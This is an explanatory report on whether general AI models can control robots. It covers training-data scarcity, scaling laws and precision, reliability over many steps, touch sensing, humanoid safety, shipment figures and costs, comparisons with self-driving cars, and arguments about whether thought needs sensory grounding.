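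The robotics company Galbot found a similar benefit in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). Astra and π0.5 together succeeded in 24 of 50 attempts at ten RoboDojo tasks, compared with 13 for Astra alone. π0.5 supplied 85.6% of the steps, and Astra corrected or replaced the rest. The pair did much better at folding clothes and building a tower, but Astra alone did better at sorting objects, where the hard part is knowing where each object belongs.

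On RoboLab, a benchmark of mostly simple tasks for a single arm, the order changed. Astra alone succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts, the pair in 46 and π0.5 alone in 18. π0.5 had been trained on RoboDojo's tasks but not on RoboLab's. Adding a trained policy seems to help when the policy has already learned roughly the right movement, and to hurt performance when it hasn't. Anthropic's tests showed that a supervisor can also hurt performance if it keeps overruling a policy that would have succeeded.

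### Will general models overtake specialised ones?

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human expertise. Researchers had spent years building knowledge of chess or speech into their programs, but systems based on large-scale search or learning then outperformed those programs. Leet and colleagues think the same may be about to happen in robotics, with general-purpose models catching up with systems built specially for robots.

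The strongest evidence for this is the jump from GPT-5.5's 0.88% to Astra's 22.48%. Anthropic's robot-dog experiment supports it too, since Benzinga reports that the improvement there came from better general models, not robotics work. Direct control has also gone beyond the role Epoch AI described for off-the-shelf models such as Gemini 3 Pro, which was to handle the thinking parts of a task, like deciding where an object belongs.

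But Sutton's argument applies less clearly here than it did to chess. A VLA also learns from data instead of following hand-written rules, so the argument doesn't favour Astra over π0.5. If anything, it counts against the hand-written parts of direct control, such as the grasping movements Astra needs to use a robot hand.

Speed is a more practical obstacle. Galbot had Astra plan the motion of a simulated walking robot, and 30 seconds of walking took 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each, or almost three hours. The robot didn't reach the goal in any of five attempts. Berman and colleagues think models would have to respond roughly a hundred times faster to balance a legged robot directly. Models could eventually become that fast, but it would be simpler to use the large model for navigation and a small, fast controller for balance. The Joint Research Team did this with Astra on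 the real humanoid, and the robot turned, walked and stopped correctly in all three attempts.

Precision is harder to judge. Astra improved with touch sensors and with extra steps, which suggests that its failures are partly due to poor information and too few tries. Both could improve without robot training. But extra tries are expensive on real hardware, and Astra failed with plugs all 11 times.

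The RoboLab results suggest that general models have probably already overtaken specialised ones at simple handling tasks that neither has practised. Tasks that depend on contact seem more likely to be split in the near term, with a general model choosing and checking the movements and a trained policy making most of them. RoboDojo's precision group would be a good place to look for a change. Under the normal step limit, Astra succeeded in 4% of attempts there, compared with 20.4% for GalaxeaVLA, the best of the ten leading entries at these tasks.

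## Is there enough data to train general robots?

Trained policies still do better than general-purpose models on tasks that need precise contact, and these policies learn from recordings of movement, which are scarce. Language models could learn from trillions of words that people had already written for other reasons, but hardly anyone had a reason to record joint angles. *Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026) points out that robot data doesn't exist until someone runs a robot or a simulator. The paper adds that physical conditions multiply. Ten positions of a mug, ten materials and ten camera angles make 1,000 combinations, and a robot that has practised each condition separately has still encountered very few of those 1,000.

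### The 100,000-year gap

In a 2025 *Science Robotics* editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held only about one year of recordings. At that rate of collection, he writes, a general-purpose robot trained on a ChatGPT-sized dataset would be available in 100,000 years.

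The editorial doesn't show the calculation, but it is easy to reproduce for text. *Five Orders of Magnitude on Purpose* (2026) puts the training text of a leading language model at roughly 15 trillion tokens. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes 1.3 tokens per word and a reading speed of 300 words a minute. That gives

15 trillion ÷ 1.3 ÷ 300 ≈ 38 billion minutes ≈ 640 million hours ≈ 73,000 years

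of reading without sleep. On the robot side, Physical Intelligence collected about 10,000 hours in a year for its π0 model, according to *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, which is 1.1 years of continuous recording. The ratio is about 64,000, so Goldberg's figure is the right order of magnitude.

An hour of reading and an hour of movement may not be equally useful as training data. The reader above takes in about 6.5 tokens a second. Video at one frame a second and 256 tokens a frame supplies about 40 times as many, but most of them repeat the previous frame. Goldberg thinks robots need more data than language models do. He told 80,000 Hours that language is a one-dimensional string drawn from about 20,000 common words, while a hand has perhaps 20 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), and the space of possible motions grows exponentially with that number.

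The number of possible poses grows exponentially with the number of joints, but the number of possible sentences also grows exponentially with their length. A hand with 20 joints, each with ten positions, would have 10²⁰ poses, while 20,000 words make about 3 × 10²¹ five-word strings. Language models learned from a tiny fraction of the possible sentences, so we can't work out how many examples a robot needs from the number of possible motions.

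Robots can record the 100,000 years of data in parallel. Ten thousand robots working around the clock would need ten years, and the roughly 570,000 robotic arms that manufacturers built in 2025 would need about nine weeks. But most industrial robots repeat a few movements, such as spot-welding, and their owners save little of the data.

Robot training data lacks variety more than it lacks hours. Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose package-sorting machines had gathered 22 years of recordings in four years, far more than the one-year dataset in his comparison. He presumably leaves those recordings out because sorting parcels teaches a robot very little about working in a kitchen.

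### Where the new data comes from

Wang Xiaogang, chairman of the Chinese company ACE Robotics, said in August 2026 that the whole industry had accumulated roughly 100,000 hours of data, which he called "far from enough" (Reuters, *ACE Robotics chairman says robot brains will have 'ChatGPT moment'*, 2026). Peike Li, an AI blogger, cites the investment firm Bessemer's estimate of about 300,000 usable hours. Much less is public. The 23 public datasets that Zholus and colleagues combined for RoboJEPA contain 6,692 hours of robot activity, some of it simulated.

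Yet individual projects in 2026 report more data than Wang's total for the industry. The figures conflict mainly because people count different things as robot data.

Teleoperation produces the data that best matches a robot, since it records the exact commands along with the pictures. But it is slow, and Goldberg says in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that eight hours of work gives "just eight more hours of data". The Shanghai company AgiBot has tried to scale up the process. Hindustan Times reports that in 2024 it opened a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" where people steer robots through tasks in purpose-built rooms, including a mock convenience store. AgiBot expects to collect more data from the robots it sells.

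Recording is cheaper without a robot. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on over 100,000 hours of recorded movements. The first stage of training uses data from hand-held grippers, which people use like tongs, and only the second stage uses robot recordings. Sunday Robotics uses no robot data for its ACT-1 model. People do household tasks in sensor gloves, and software converts their hand movements into ones the robot can make, according to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026).

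Having people wear cameras or light sensors while they work is cheaper still. ACE does this on production lines and expects to collect "tens of millions of hours" within two years, though Wang has an interest in promoting the company. Asimov, a San Francisco startup, sometimes pays a worker's entire salary in return for the recordings. It also runs a cleaning service whose cleaners wear sensors. The first three-hour visit is free and later ones start at $10 an hour, which suggests that a second recording of the same kitchen is worth less than the first.

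Dyna Robotics has the largest collection. It claims to have trained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of first-person video, but the video contains no robot commands.

| Source | What it records | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperated robots | Pictures and the exact command to each motor | Cheap hours, varied places, often touch |
| Hand-held grippers | The path of a gripper in real surroundings | The robot arm's joints and their limits |
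| Sensor gloves | The movements of human fingers | The robot's own body |
| First-person video | Hands and objects in ordinary work | Forces, hidden fingers, robot commands |
| Simulation | Any movement, in almost unlimited amounts | Accurate friction and contact |
| Robots at work | Real jobs, including the failures | Variety, since each robot does few jobs |

### Learning from human hands

Goldberg doubted that video could supply the missing data. He estimated that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software cannot recover precise finger movements from two-dimensional images, and he did not expect a solution in the foreseeable future. However, experiments in 2026 suggest that robots can learn a lot from much less precise data.

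In *Motus2*, Bi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this with a two-armed robot with fingered hands. Their human-video collection totals about 130,000 hours, more than three-quarters of it from a single open dataset with a resolution of only 480 × 360 pixels. They gave three versions of a model the same final training on five tasks, then ran 20 attempts per task with each version. The version that started from an ordinary video generator never succeeded. The one that had also learned from human video succeeded in 51% of attempts. A further stage of training on just over 100 hours of data, mostly from robots, raised this to 84%.

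The final version screwed in a light bulb in 90% of attempts. A year earlier, Goldberg had cited changing a light bulb as something no robot could do. Bi and colleagues' robot needed demonstrations of each task, so the result is evidence that human video makes a new skill easier to teach, but much weaker evidence that a robot can work in an unfamiliar house without further training.

Other groups also find that adding human video helps. *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026) kept the amount of robot data fixed while increasing human video to 53,000 hours. Scores rose with each increase, reaching 97.5 on tasks the model had seen and 72.4 on tasks it hadn't. *SALA* (2026) added 2,678 hours of human video to 888 hours of teleoperation and predicted the robot's movements more accurately than with teleoperation alone.

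### Working out a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates a model's error to the amount of data, the size of the model or the computing power used to train it. Developers use scaling laws to estimate what a larger training run would achieve before paying for it.

Bi and colleagues trained models on 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of two-camera human video. They tested how well each model predicted hand movements in recordings it had not seen, and fitted this formula:

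error ≈ 0.101 − 0.005 × ln(hours)

The natural logarithm, ln, goes up by about 2.3 whenever the hours increase tenfold, so each tenfold increase cuts the error by about 0.0115:

| Hours | Calculation | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.101 − 0.005 × 7.60 | 0.063 |
| 20,000 | 0.101 − 0.005 × 9.90 | 0.0515 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.101 − 0.005 × 13.82 | 0.032 |

The first 18,000 extra hours buy an improvement of 0.0115. The next improvement of that size takes 180,000 more.

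The last row is a guess, since a million hours is 50 times the largest amount measured. The published slope of 0.005 could have been rounded from anything between 0.0045 and 0.0055, and that alone would put the error at a million hours anywhere from about 0.039 to 0.025.

The formula must also fail eventually, because it reaches zero at about 590 million hours and then turns negative, and an average of squared errors cannot be negative. The real curve should flatten well before that, since even a perfect model cannot predict which way the next person will reach around a tap.

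Many scaling laws therefore include a floor, an error that remains however much computing power goes into training. Zholus and colleagues fitted a scaling law of this kind to RoboJEPA, the model that predicts how a scene will change when a robot moves. They estimated floors of about 0.2 on real-robot recordings and 0.17 in simulated kitchens, and concluded that RoboJEPA was "close to saturation" under its current training and data budget.

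The floor depends on the training method, so it isn't a fixed limit on what bigger training runs can achieve. It fell when the researchers used sharper images and trained the model to predict ten steps ahead instead of two. The estimate also depends on the formula. A simpler formula put the floor for simulated kitchens at only 0.075, but it predicted the largest models' performance less accurately.

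### Lower error and finished tasks

Prediction error is an imperfect guide to whether a robot can finish a task, because it averages over every moment of a movement. When an arm plugs in a kettle, most of the movement is the reach towards the wall, so a model can lower its average error by predicting the reach better without getting any better at the last few millimetres needed to insert the plug.

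The evidence conflicts. *EgoScale* (2026), which trained on 20,854 hours of human video, found that prediction error correlated strongly with performance on real robots. NVIDIA reports that this training raised the average success rate by 54% over a policy without it. Zholus and colleagues also found a strong correlation overall, but in one test that required the arm to reach around an obstacle, smaller models often beat larger ones until the team changed the training method.

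Individual tasks can also improve in jumps. Dyna trained its model on four amounts of video and tested it on 14 tasks after some additional robot training. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* gives the company's results:

| Hours of human video | Overall score | Turning a lockbox key |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 28% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 45% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% | 90% |

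At 100,000 hours, human video still looked useless for the key-turning task. The overall score rose by an average of 11 points with each tenfold increase in hours. At that pace, the 10 million hours that Dyna is aiming for would bring the score to about 64%. These are the company's own figures for tasks it chose, and nobody else seems to have repeated the experiment at this scale.

### The price of precision

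Making a robot more reliable takes much more data when the task leaves little room for error. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to push a square peg into a square hole, and varied the clearance from 10 millimetres down to 4. By their fitted curves, halving the failure rate takes about 2.6 times as many demonstrations at 10 millimetres and about 38 times as many at 4.

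They then fitted a formula for the number of demonstrations, N, that the arm needs to reach a given success rate:

log₂ N = m / (P − c) + n

P is the clearance in millimetres, and m and n are constants fitted for each success rate. The important term is c, the finest clearance the system can learn to handle, which was 2.35 millimetres here. As P approaches c, the fraction grows without limit. Xu and colleagues don't state the base of the logarithm, but only base 2 fits the 200 to 2,000 demonstrations they used. For 90% success, m is 28.62 and n is 7.42, so at a clearance of 5 millimetres log₂ N = 28.62 / (5 − 2.35) + 7.42 ≈ 18.2, and N is about 305,000.

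| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | about 430 | about 2,300 |
| 5 mm | about 1,900 | about 305,000 |
| 4 mm | about 7,300 | about 29 million |

The largest numbers are extrapolations far beyond the experiment, so they are better read as "impractically large" than as actual counts. All the tests were also run in simulation. Still, the pattern is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to get robots to do precise work by collecting more of the same data.

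The limit c, however, depends on the robot's cameras and the demonstrations. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised it to 3.85 millimetres, while changing the demonstrations lowered it to 1.27 millimetres. The original demonstrations came from a cautious program that paused at the hole to realign the peg, and the picture did not show whether the policy should realign or push. Xu and colleagues replaced this program with one that pushed straight in. The new program succeeded only about half the time at a clearance of 5 millimetres, but they kept only the successful attempts, and the policy learned much more from them.

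### Which side the measurements favour

Results from 2026 count against the strong form of Goldberg's argument, that robots need about as many years of their own recordings as language models had of text. In the Motus2 experiment, a robot went from failing every attempt to succeeding in most of them after training on human video and about 100 hours of further data. Goldberg was right that video doesn't provide exact finger movements, but a model can learn a good deal without them.

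His more modest claim, that data alone is a slow route to useful robots, is better supported. Under Bi and colleagues' law, each equal improvement requires ten times as many hours of data as the one before, and Dyna's score was still only 53% at a million hours. A wrist camera and clearer demonstrations helped Xu and colleagues more than any realistic number of extra recordings could have.

Goldberg proposes combining learned models with conventional engineering, so that robots become reliable enough to sell and can then collect data as they work. Waymo's driverless taxis and Ambi's sorters already do this. Robots can also learn from their failures. Bi and colleagues had their model practise inside its own predictions and choose the most promising of several movements, which raised its success rate on two tasks from 65% to 75%. The gain is only four more successes in 40 attempts, but it required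 no new demonstrations.

More video of people will probably help robots load a dishwasher well before it helps them loosen a seized pipe joint, because loosening the joint depends on forces that a camera cannot record.

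## Why is a robot that succeeds once not yet a useful worker?

Loading a dishwasher means handling one item after another, and a robot can be good at every step yet bad at the whole job. Suppose the job has 20 steps, each step has the same chance of success, and one failure spoils everything. The chance of finishing is the chance per step multiplied by itself 20 times:

| Success per step | Calculation | Jobs finished |
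|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95²⁰ | 36% |
| 99% | 0.99²⁰ | 82% |
| 99.9% | 0.999²⁰ | 98% |

To finish 99% of jobs, the robot would need to get 99.95% of steps right. This assumes that failures are independent, but real ones tend to cluster. A robot that can't see clear glass will fail with every wine glass, so it may do well in one kitchen and be useless in the next.

A worker also has to repeat the job. As Hindustan Times puts it, building a robot that can do a task once is much easier than building one that can do it hundreds of times a day for years. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives the example of a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99% of them right, which still leaves 100 mistakes. Over an eight-hour shift, that is about one every five minutes, so someone would have to stay close by. At 99.99%, it would make one mistake a day, and one person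 could look after many robots.

### When trying again helps

Retrying works if the robot notices that it has failed and can still reach the object. If the robot that succeeds at 95% of steps gets one retry per step, both tries fail only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, so it finishes 0.9975²⁰ ≈ 95% of its 20-step jobs instead of 36%. GPT-6 Astra's success rate in simulation roughly tripled for the same reason when researchers gave it more steps.

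A robot can't retry after it has dropped a glass on a stone floor. Suppose each try has a 95% chance of success, a 4% chance of a harmless miss and a 1% chance of a breakage. Even with unlimited retries after harmless misses, the robot completes a step only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.01) ≈ 99% of the time, and a 20-step task 81% of the time. To do better, it has to break fewer things.

Failures the robot doesn't notice do similar damage, because it starts the next step with the last one unfinished. Retries also take time, which matters little with dishes but a lot on a production line, where a delay holds up the next machine.

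### What cameras leave out

People notice many of their own slips by touch, before anything falls. In September 2025, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that robots will not match human hands until engineers can give them a similar sense of touch. Brooks has built robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner. His current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the question.

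A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. They register pressure, stretching and the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fumbles several matches and takes about four times as long, although she can see well and still feel the forces in her muscles.

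Brooks's main argument is that robots lack data on touch. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models learned from enormous numbers of recordings, which existed because people had long been able to store and send sounds, pictures and words. Nobody has an equivalent for touch. Figure and Tesla, two American companies developing humanoids, nevertheless announced in 2025 that they would train their robots on video of people working, which shows how hands move but not what they feel. Brooks concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

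He also argues that those earlier systems never learned from raw signals alone, because engineers built knowledge of human hearing and vision into them. This is less true of newer vision models, which cut an image into plain patches and learn most of the rest, but that doesn't weaken his point about missing touch recordings.

Several readers disagreed in the essay's comments. One pointed out that sceptics had made the same argument about language, which they thought no machine could learn without experience of the things that words refer to. Language models then learned it from text. The same reader conceded that there is no internet-sized collection of data on dexterity. Another mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently. Brooks replied that she moves very differently from other people and could not do most factory jobs. Without touch, nobody can reach into a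 bag, tell the objects apart and pull out the right one.

A third reader objected that the match experiment shows only what happens when someone loses a sense she has always relied on. The reader suggested that a machine that never had touch might learn to use other signals, such as infrared or ultrasound. Brooks answered that he accepts the use of other sensors and is criticizing only the attempt to learn from ordinary cameras alone.

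Experiments in 2026 support this narrower claim. Astra did much better on tasks that depend on contact when it received force readings as well as camera images. But a robot that had learned largely from human video screwed in light bulbs reliably after some robot training. A robot can therefore do more with cameras than Brooks's essay suggests, at least on a task it has practised.

### Hands, wires and batteries

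Hindustan Times reports that the best robot hands match or surpass the dexterity of a human hand, while Rachman and colleagues say they fall far short. The two probably mean different things by dexterity, since a robot's fingers can bend as far and as fast as a person's but still sense far less by touch.

Durability is a separate problem, because according to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers strong and long-lasting enough for industrial work. Most robots still use suction cups or two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties of two-fingered gripper. Retailers have changed their packaging to suit suction cups, which grip soft parcels easily. Adapting the work to a simple gripper has so far been cheaper than building a hand that can do everything.

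The wires inside a robot's arm bend with every movement and eventually break. Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants its wires to survive at least 20 million bends, Hindustan Times reports. A joint that bends 10,000 times a day would reach that number in about five and a half years, and one that bends 50,000 times a day in just over a year.

A bigger battery lets a robot work longer but makes it heavier, so it uses more energy to move. At the 2026 Beijing half marathon for humanoids, teams used batteries they could change without switching the robot off, according to IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026). A factory could do the same, but it would need spare batteries and a person or another robot to change them.

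### Safety beside people

Engineers call a machine safe when they have reduced its risks to an acceptable level, based on how likely an injury is and how serious it would be. The international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. A factory can keep people and robots apart with fences, or with sensors that stop the robot when someone comes near. It can also let them share a space if the robot moves too slowly and with too little force to hurt anyone. Testers check this by having the arm strike an instrument that gives way like a human hand or chest, then comparing the force and pressure with limits that reflect when people begin to feel pain.

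These methods suit an arm bolted to the floor, which can simply stop. A two-legged robot falls over when it loses power, so cutting the power, the usual response to an emergency, can create a new danger.

Legged robots can also hurt people while trying to stay upright. Brooks explains that today's humanoids are stiff and use powerful motors to correct each wobble. If the robot falls anyway, its fast-moving legs can hit someone hard. He advises staying at least three metres from a full-size humanoid while it is walking.

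Small humanoids are misleading evidence of how safe large ones would be. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions and materials, has 2³ = 8 times the mass. In a fall, that mass also drops from twice the height, so the energy is about 16 times as large. Brooks puts the increase in energy at eight times, which accounts for the added mass but not the added height.

A commenter who appears to work for Agility Robotics, the maker of the humanoid Digit, replied that separating robots from people is normal in industry and that work is under way to extend the standards to humanoids. The commenter gave two years as a conservative estimate for when a robot could leave its enclosure. Brooks was unconvinced, having once stood much too close to a Digit when it fell. In June 2026, Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited* still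 listed the lack of established safety standards as a key barrier to using humanoids around people.

A humanoid robot is much less useful if it has to be fenced off from people. Robots are usually given a human shape so they can work in places designed for people, and people are usually in those places.

### What humanoids do at work

IDC counts more than 18,000 humanoids shipped in 2025, more than 85% of them for performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Omdia estimates the total at about 13,000 (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). Interact Analysis counts more than 20,000 produced, of which only about 10% went into what it calls real-world applications. Despite their different totals, IDC and Interact Analysis broadly agree that few humanoids were doing ordinary work.

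Two estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 seem to contradict each other about how the robots are used. Smart Analytics Global counts about 19,100 shipments, with more than 70% going to "industrial and commercial" use, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counts more than 22,000, with more than 60% going to entertainment, data production and research, about 19% to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing and logistics.

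The different totals can't explain this. Smart Analytics Global's 70% of 19,100 is about 13,400 robots, while Counterpoint's service, manufacturing and warehouse categories make up 37% of 22,000, or about 8,100. Smart Analytics Global therefore counts over 5,000 more working robots from a smaller total. Yet the two firms rank the same five manufacturers in the same order, as Counterpoint Research notes, so they seem to be describing much the same robots.

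The most likely explanation is a broad meaning of "commercial", which TechRepublic's account does not define. The word could cover renting out a dancing robot for a shop opening. AgiBot, the largest manufacturer, lists performances, guided tours and data collection among its robots' commercial uses, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026). But Smart Analytics Global mentions performances separately when it describes the customers of AgiBot's rival Unitree, so it may instead be counting robots that companies bought to collect training data.

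Counterpoint's breakdown is more useful here because it separates factories from theme parks. By its figures, about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in six months. ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports that parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter, while industrial projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage. AgiBot expected to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year.

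A Chinese industry committee claims that China alone shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). That is about double the other two counts, presumably because the committee defines humanoids more broadly.

A sale also doesn't prove that a robot pays for itself. Many of China's 2025 robot orders came from state-owned enterprises, according to a Morgan Stanley analysis in Fortune (2026). Interact Analysis found that subsidies, strategic investments and supply-chain partnerships drove most real-world projects that year.

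### What a robot's hour costs

Humanoids have become much cheaper. Hindustan Times reports that Unitree's average price fell 72%, from 593,400 yuan (about $82,600) in 2023 to 166,400 yuan in 2025. Smart Analytics Global forecasts that 60,000 robots will bring in about $1.6 billion in 2026, or roughly $27,000 each.

Factory models cost more. UBTECH sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, which brought in 41% of its 2 billion yuan in revenue, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size*. That averages about 760,000 yuan ($110,000) per robot, though the revenue may include some services.

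The purchase price of a $110,000 robot comes to about $4.60 per hour if it works 16 hours a day, 300 days a year, for five years. If the robot works at half a person's speed, it needs two hours to do what a person does in one, so that work costs about $9.20. If it also wears out after one year instead of five, the cost rises to about $46, not counting repairs, electricity or the wages of whoever frees it when it gets stuck. Speed and durability can therefore matter more than a further price cut.

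### Measured output

Counterpoint Research reports that AgiBot's G2 humanoid works on production lines at Longcheer, which makes consumer electronics, and Joyson, which makes car parts. Galbot has tested its humanoids at the battery maker CATL. Counterpoint does not give the figures a factory manager would want most, such as parts per hour and how often a person has to step in.

Two American manufacturers have reported how much work their robots have done. Figure said in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in about 1,250 hours, or about one part every 50 seconds. It also said that the forearm broke most often. In the same month, Agility announced that its robot Digit had moved more than 100,000 plastic crates at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO. Each job repeats a few movements.

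These were small projects. Figure, Agility and Apptronik each shipped only tens of robots in 2025, mostly for pilots, according to IDC figures in IT Brief Australia. GXO has signed a letter of intent for up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids, but the actual number will depend on the robots' productivity, safety and operating results, according to TrendForce's *Global Hi-Tech Industry Research Report* (2026).

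The clearest time saving comes from a non-humanoid machine. The Chinese company Robot++ makes robots that cling to steel walls with magnets, grind the welds and check them for cracks. An engineer at the company told Global Times that the robots finish a 3,000-cubic-metre tank in four days, while workers need scaffolding and 15 days to a month. This is also a company's own claim, but the machine has an obvious advantage over people on a curved steel wall. A humanoid on a production line, by contrast, has to compete with people at tasks they do well, and with conventional robots that already do repetitive work quickly.

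The research firm Gartner (2026) predicts that through 2028 fewer than 100 companies will move humanoid robots beyond experiments in manufacturing and supply chains, and that fewer than 20 will use them in production. Close to 200 trial projects already exist, according to The Robot Report. Gartner's reasons include problems with dexterity, adaptability, battery life and cost, according to Global Times (2026). Gartner expects warehouses to prefer "polyfunctional" robots, which do several jobs but aren't human-shaped.

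The forecast is about the number of companies, not robots, so it could be right even if a few large users had thousands of humanoids. It also dates from January 2026, months before general-purpose models were shown to be able to control robot arms. Those models increase adaptability but don't improve the robots' batteries or fingers. Unitree, which has good reason to be optimistic, warned investors in October that the industry was still at an early stage of commercialisation.

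### The comparison with self-driving cars

In 1995, two Carnegie Mellon researchers crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for about 98% of the 2,800-mile journey. They worked the pedals and steered the other 2%, more than 50 miles, themselves. Waymo began charging passengers in Phoenix in 2018, at first with safety drivers in the cars, and opened its driverless service to the general public there in 2020. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. It took 25 years to get from an impressive demonstration to a driverless public service, and several more to build a large business.

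Brooks points out that "self-driving" used to mean a car needed no human help. Now it means nobody sits in the driver's seat, while people monitor the cars from elsewhere and occasionally send instructions. Robots could be supervised the same way. Some companies already pay workers in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of delivery robots, according to Hindustan Times. If a remote worker can fix a mistake in 30 seconds, a robot that makes ten mistakes an hour needs five minutes of help an hour, so one person could in principle look after about a dozen robots.

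Robots may improve faster than the history of self-driving cars suggests. Waymo's engineers began without today's large multimodal models, which can already recognise most objects and interpret instructions. Many robot mistakes also do less harm than a misjudged junction, which can kill someone. A robot that drops a sock can pick it up. Interact Analysis expects highly autonomous humanoids to start in jobs that tolerate slow work and errors, and it puts the commercial turning point after 2032.

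In other ways, robots have a harder problem than self-driving cars. Driving is one task, done on roads that governments mark and regulate, and it mostly requires avoiding contact with other objects. A general robot has to handle objects all day, and each new task may need a different grip. Carmakers had also spent a century making cars durable before anyone tried to automate them, while robot makers are still developing the fingers their machines need.

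The comparison suggests that robots will become useful in some jobs sooner than in others. A robot that sorts laundry behind a fence could be worth buying even with an error rate that would be unacceptable in a driverless car. One that lifts a patient out of bed must be at least as reliable as a driverless car, and it must also be safe while touching someone.

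## Does full capability require a body?

A fully capable AI needs a body to do physical work, such as lifting a patient out of bed. It is harder to say whether the AI must also have learned through a body. If so, companies can't reach full capability by training a model on text and pictures and then attaching a robotic arm. Otherwise, a model trained that way can learn to use the arm as it would any other tool.

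People who say AI needs a body may be making any of three claims. The first, about meaning, is that without a body, or at least senses, a system's words don't refer to anything, so it doesn't understand them. The second, about learning, is that such a system can't find out how the world works, or needs far too much data to do so. The third, about physical work, is that a system can't control a body well unless it has learned through one. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, they might think a model can understand the word "mug" without a body but can't handle a mug well until it has learned through one.

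### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the classic argument about meaning, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) imagines someone who has to learn Chinese as a first language using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains one meaningless symbol with more meaningless symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Codebreakers can work out ancient languages from texts alone, but they already have a first language and experience of the world.

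Harnad criticized the symbolic AI of his time, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules based only on the symbols' shapes. Any meaning came from the people who read the output. He concluded that such symbols need grounding, a link to the things they stand for. He also rejected the idea that engineers could simply add a camera afterwards, because most of the problem is identifying things, such as horses, in what the camera records.

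Harnad's own solution starts with names for categories that a system has learned to recognise through its senses. The system can then combine these names. If it recognises horses and stripes, for example, it could understand "zebra" as a striped horse without having seen a zebra. Harnad suggested using neural networks to learn the categories, and the vision encoder in a multimodal model does something similar. His argument is therefore much stronger against a model that has only read text than against one that also takes in pictures. His solution also relies more on sensing objects than on handling them.

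In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, becomes very good at predicting the replies, and then starts answering in one person's place. Its small talk is convincing. But when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller hold that meaning links words to something outside language, and that a system trained only on words can't learn that link.

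The obvious reply is that the octopus has heard too little language. It has overheard only two islanders, while a language model has been trained on many accounts of bears, sticks and weapons, and can give sensible advice about all three. This weakens the prediction that such a system will fail a sensitive enough test, but it doesn't settle whether a system that passes understands what it is saying.

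### Could something think without ever sensing?

The philosopher David Chalmers takes on the more general view behind these arguments. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, puts it like this:

1. Language models have no senses.
2. Genuine thought requires senses.
3. So language models have no genuine thought.

Chalmers mainly attacks the second premise. He asks the reader to imagine a "pure thinker", a being that has never sensed anything and has no mental images, but can judge that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many primes. The idea seems coherent, and he holds that whatever we can coherently conceive of is possible unless some further discovery rules it out.

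Chalmers then looks for such a discovery in theories that tie thought to sensory experience, the environment, the body or action. Each theory has a weak version, in which some thinking depends on these things, and a strong version, in which all thinking does. He finds the weak versions plausible, but only a strong version would rule out the pure thinker, and he thinks the evidence for the strong versions is poor. In people, for example, mathematical concepts don't seem to consist of sensory representations.

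A being that could also read and write would know much more. Like most people, it could think about Barack Obama without having met him, because other people's use of his name would connect it to him. Language would give it the link to the world that the octopus seemed to lack.

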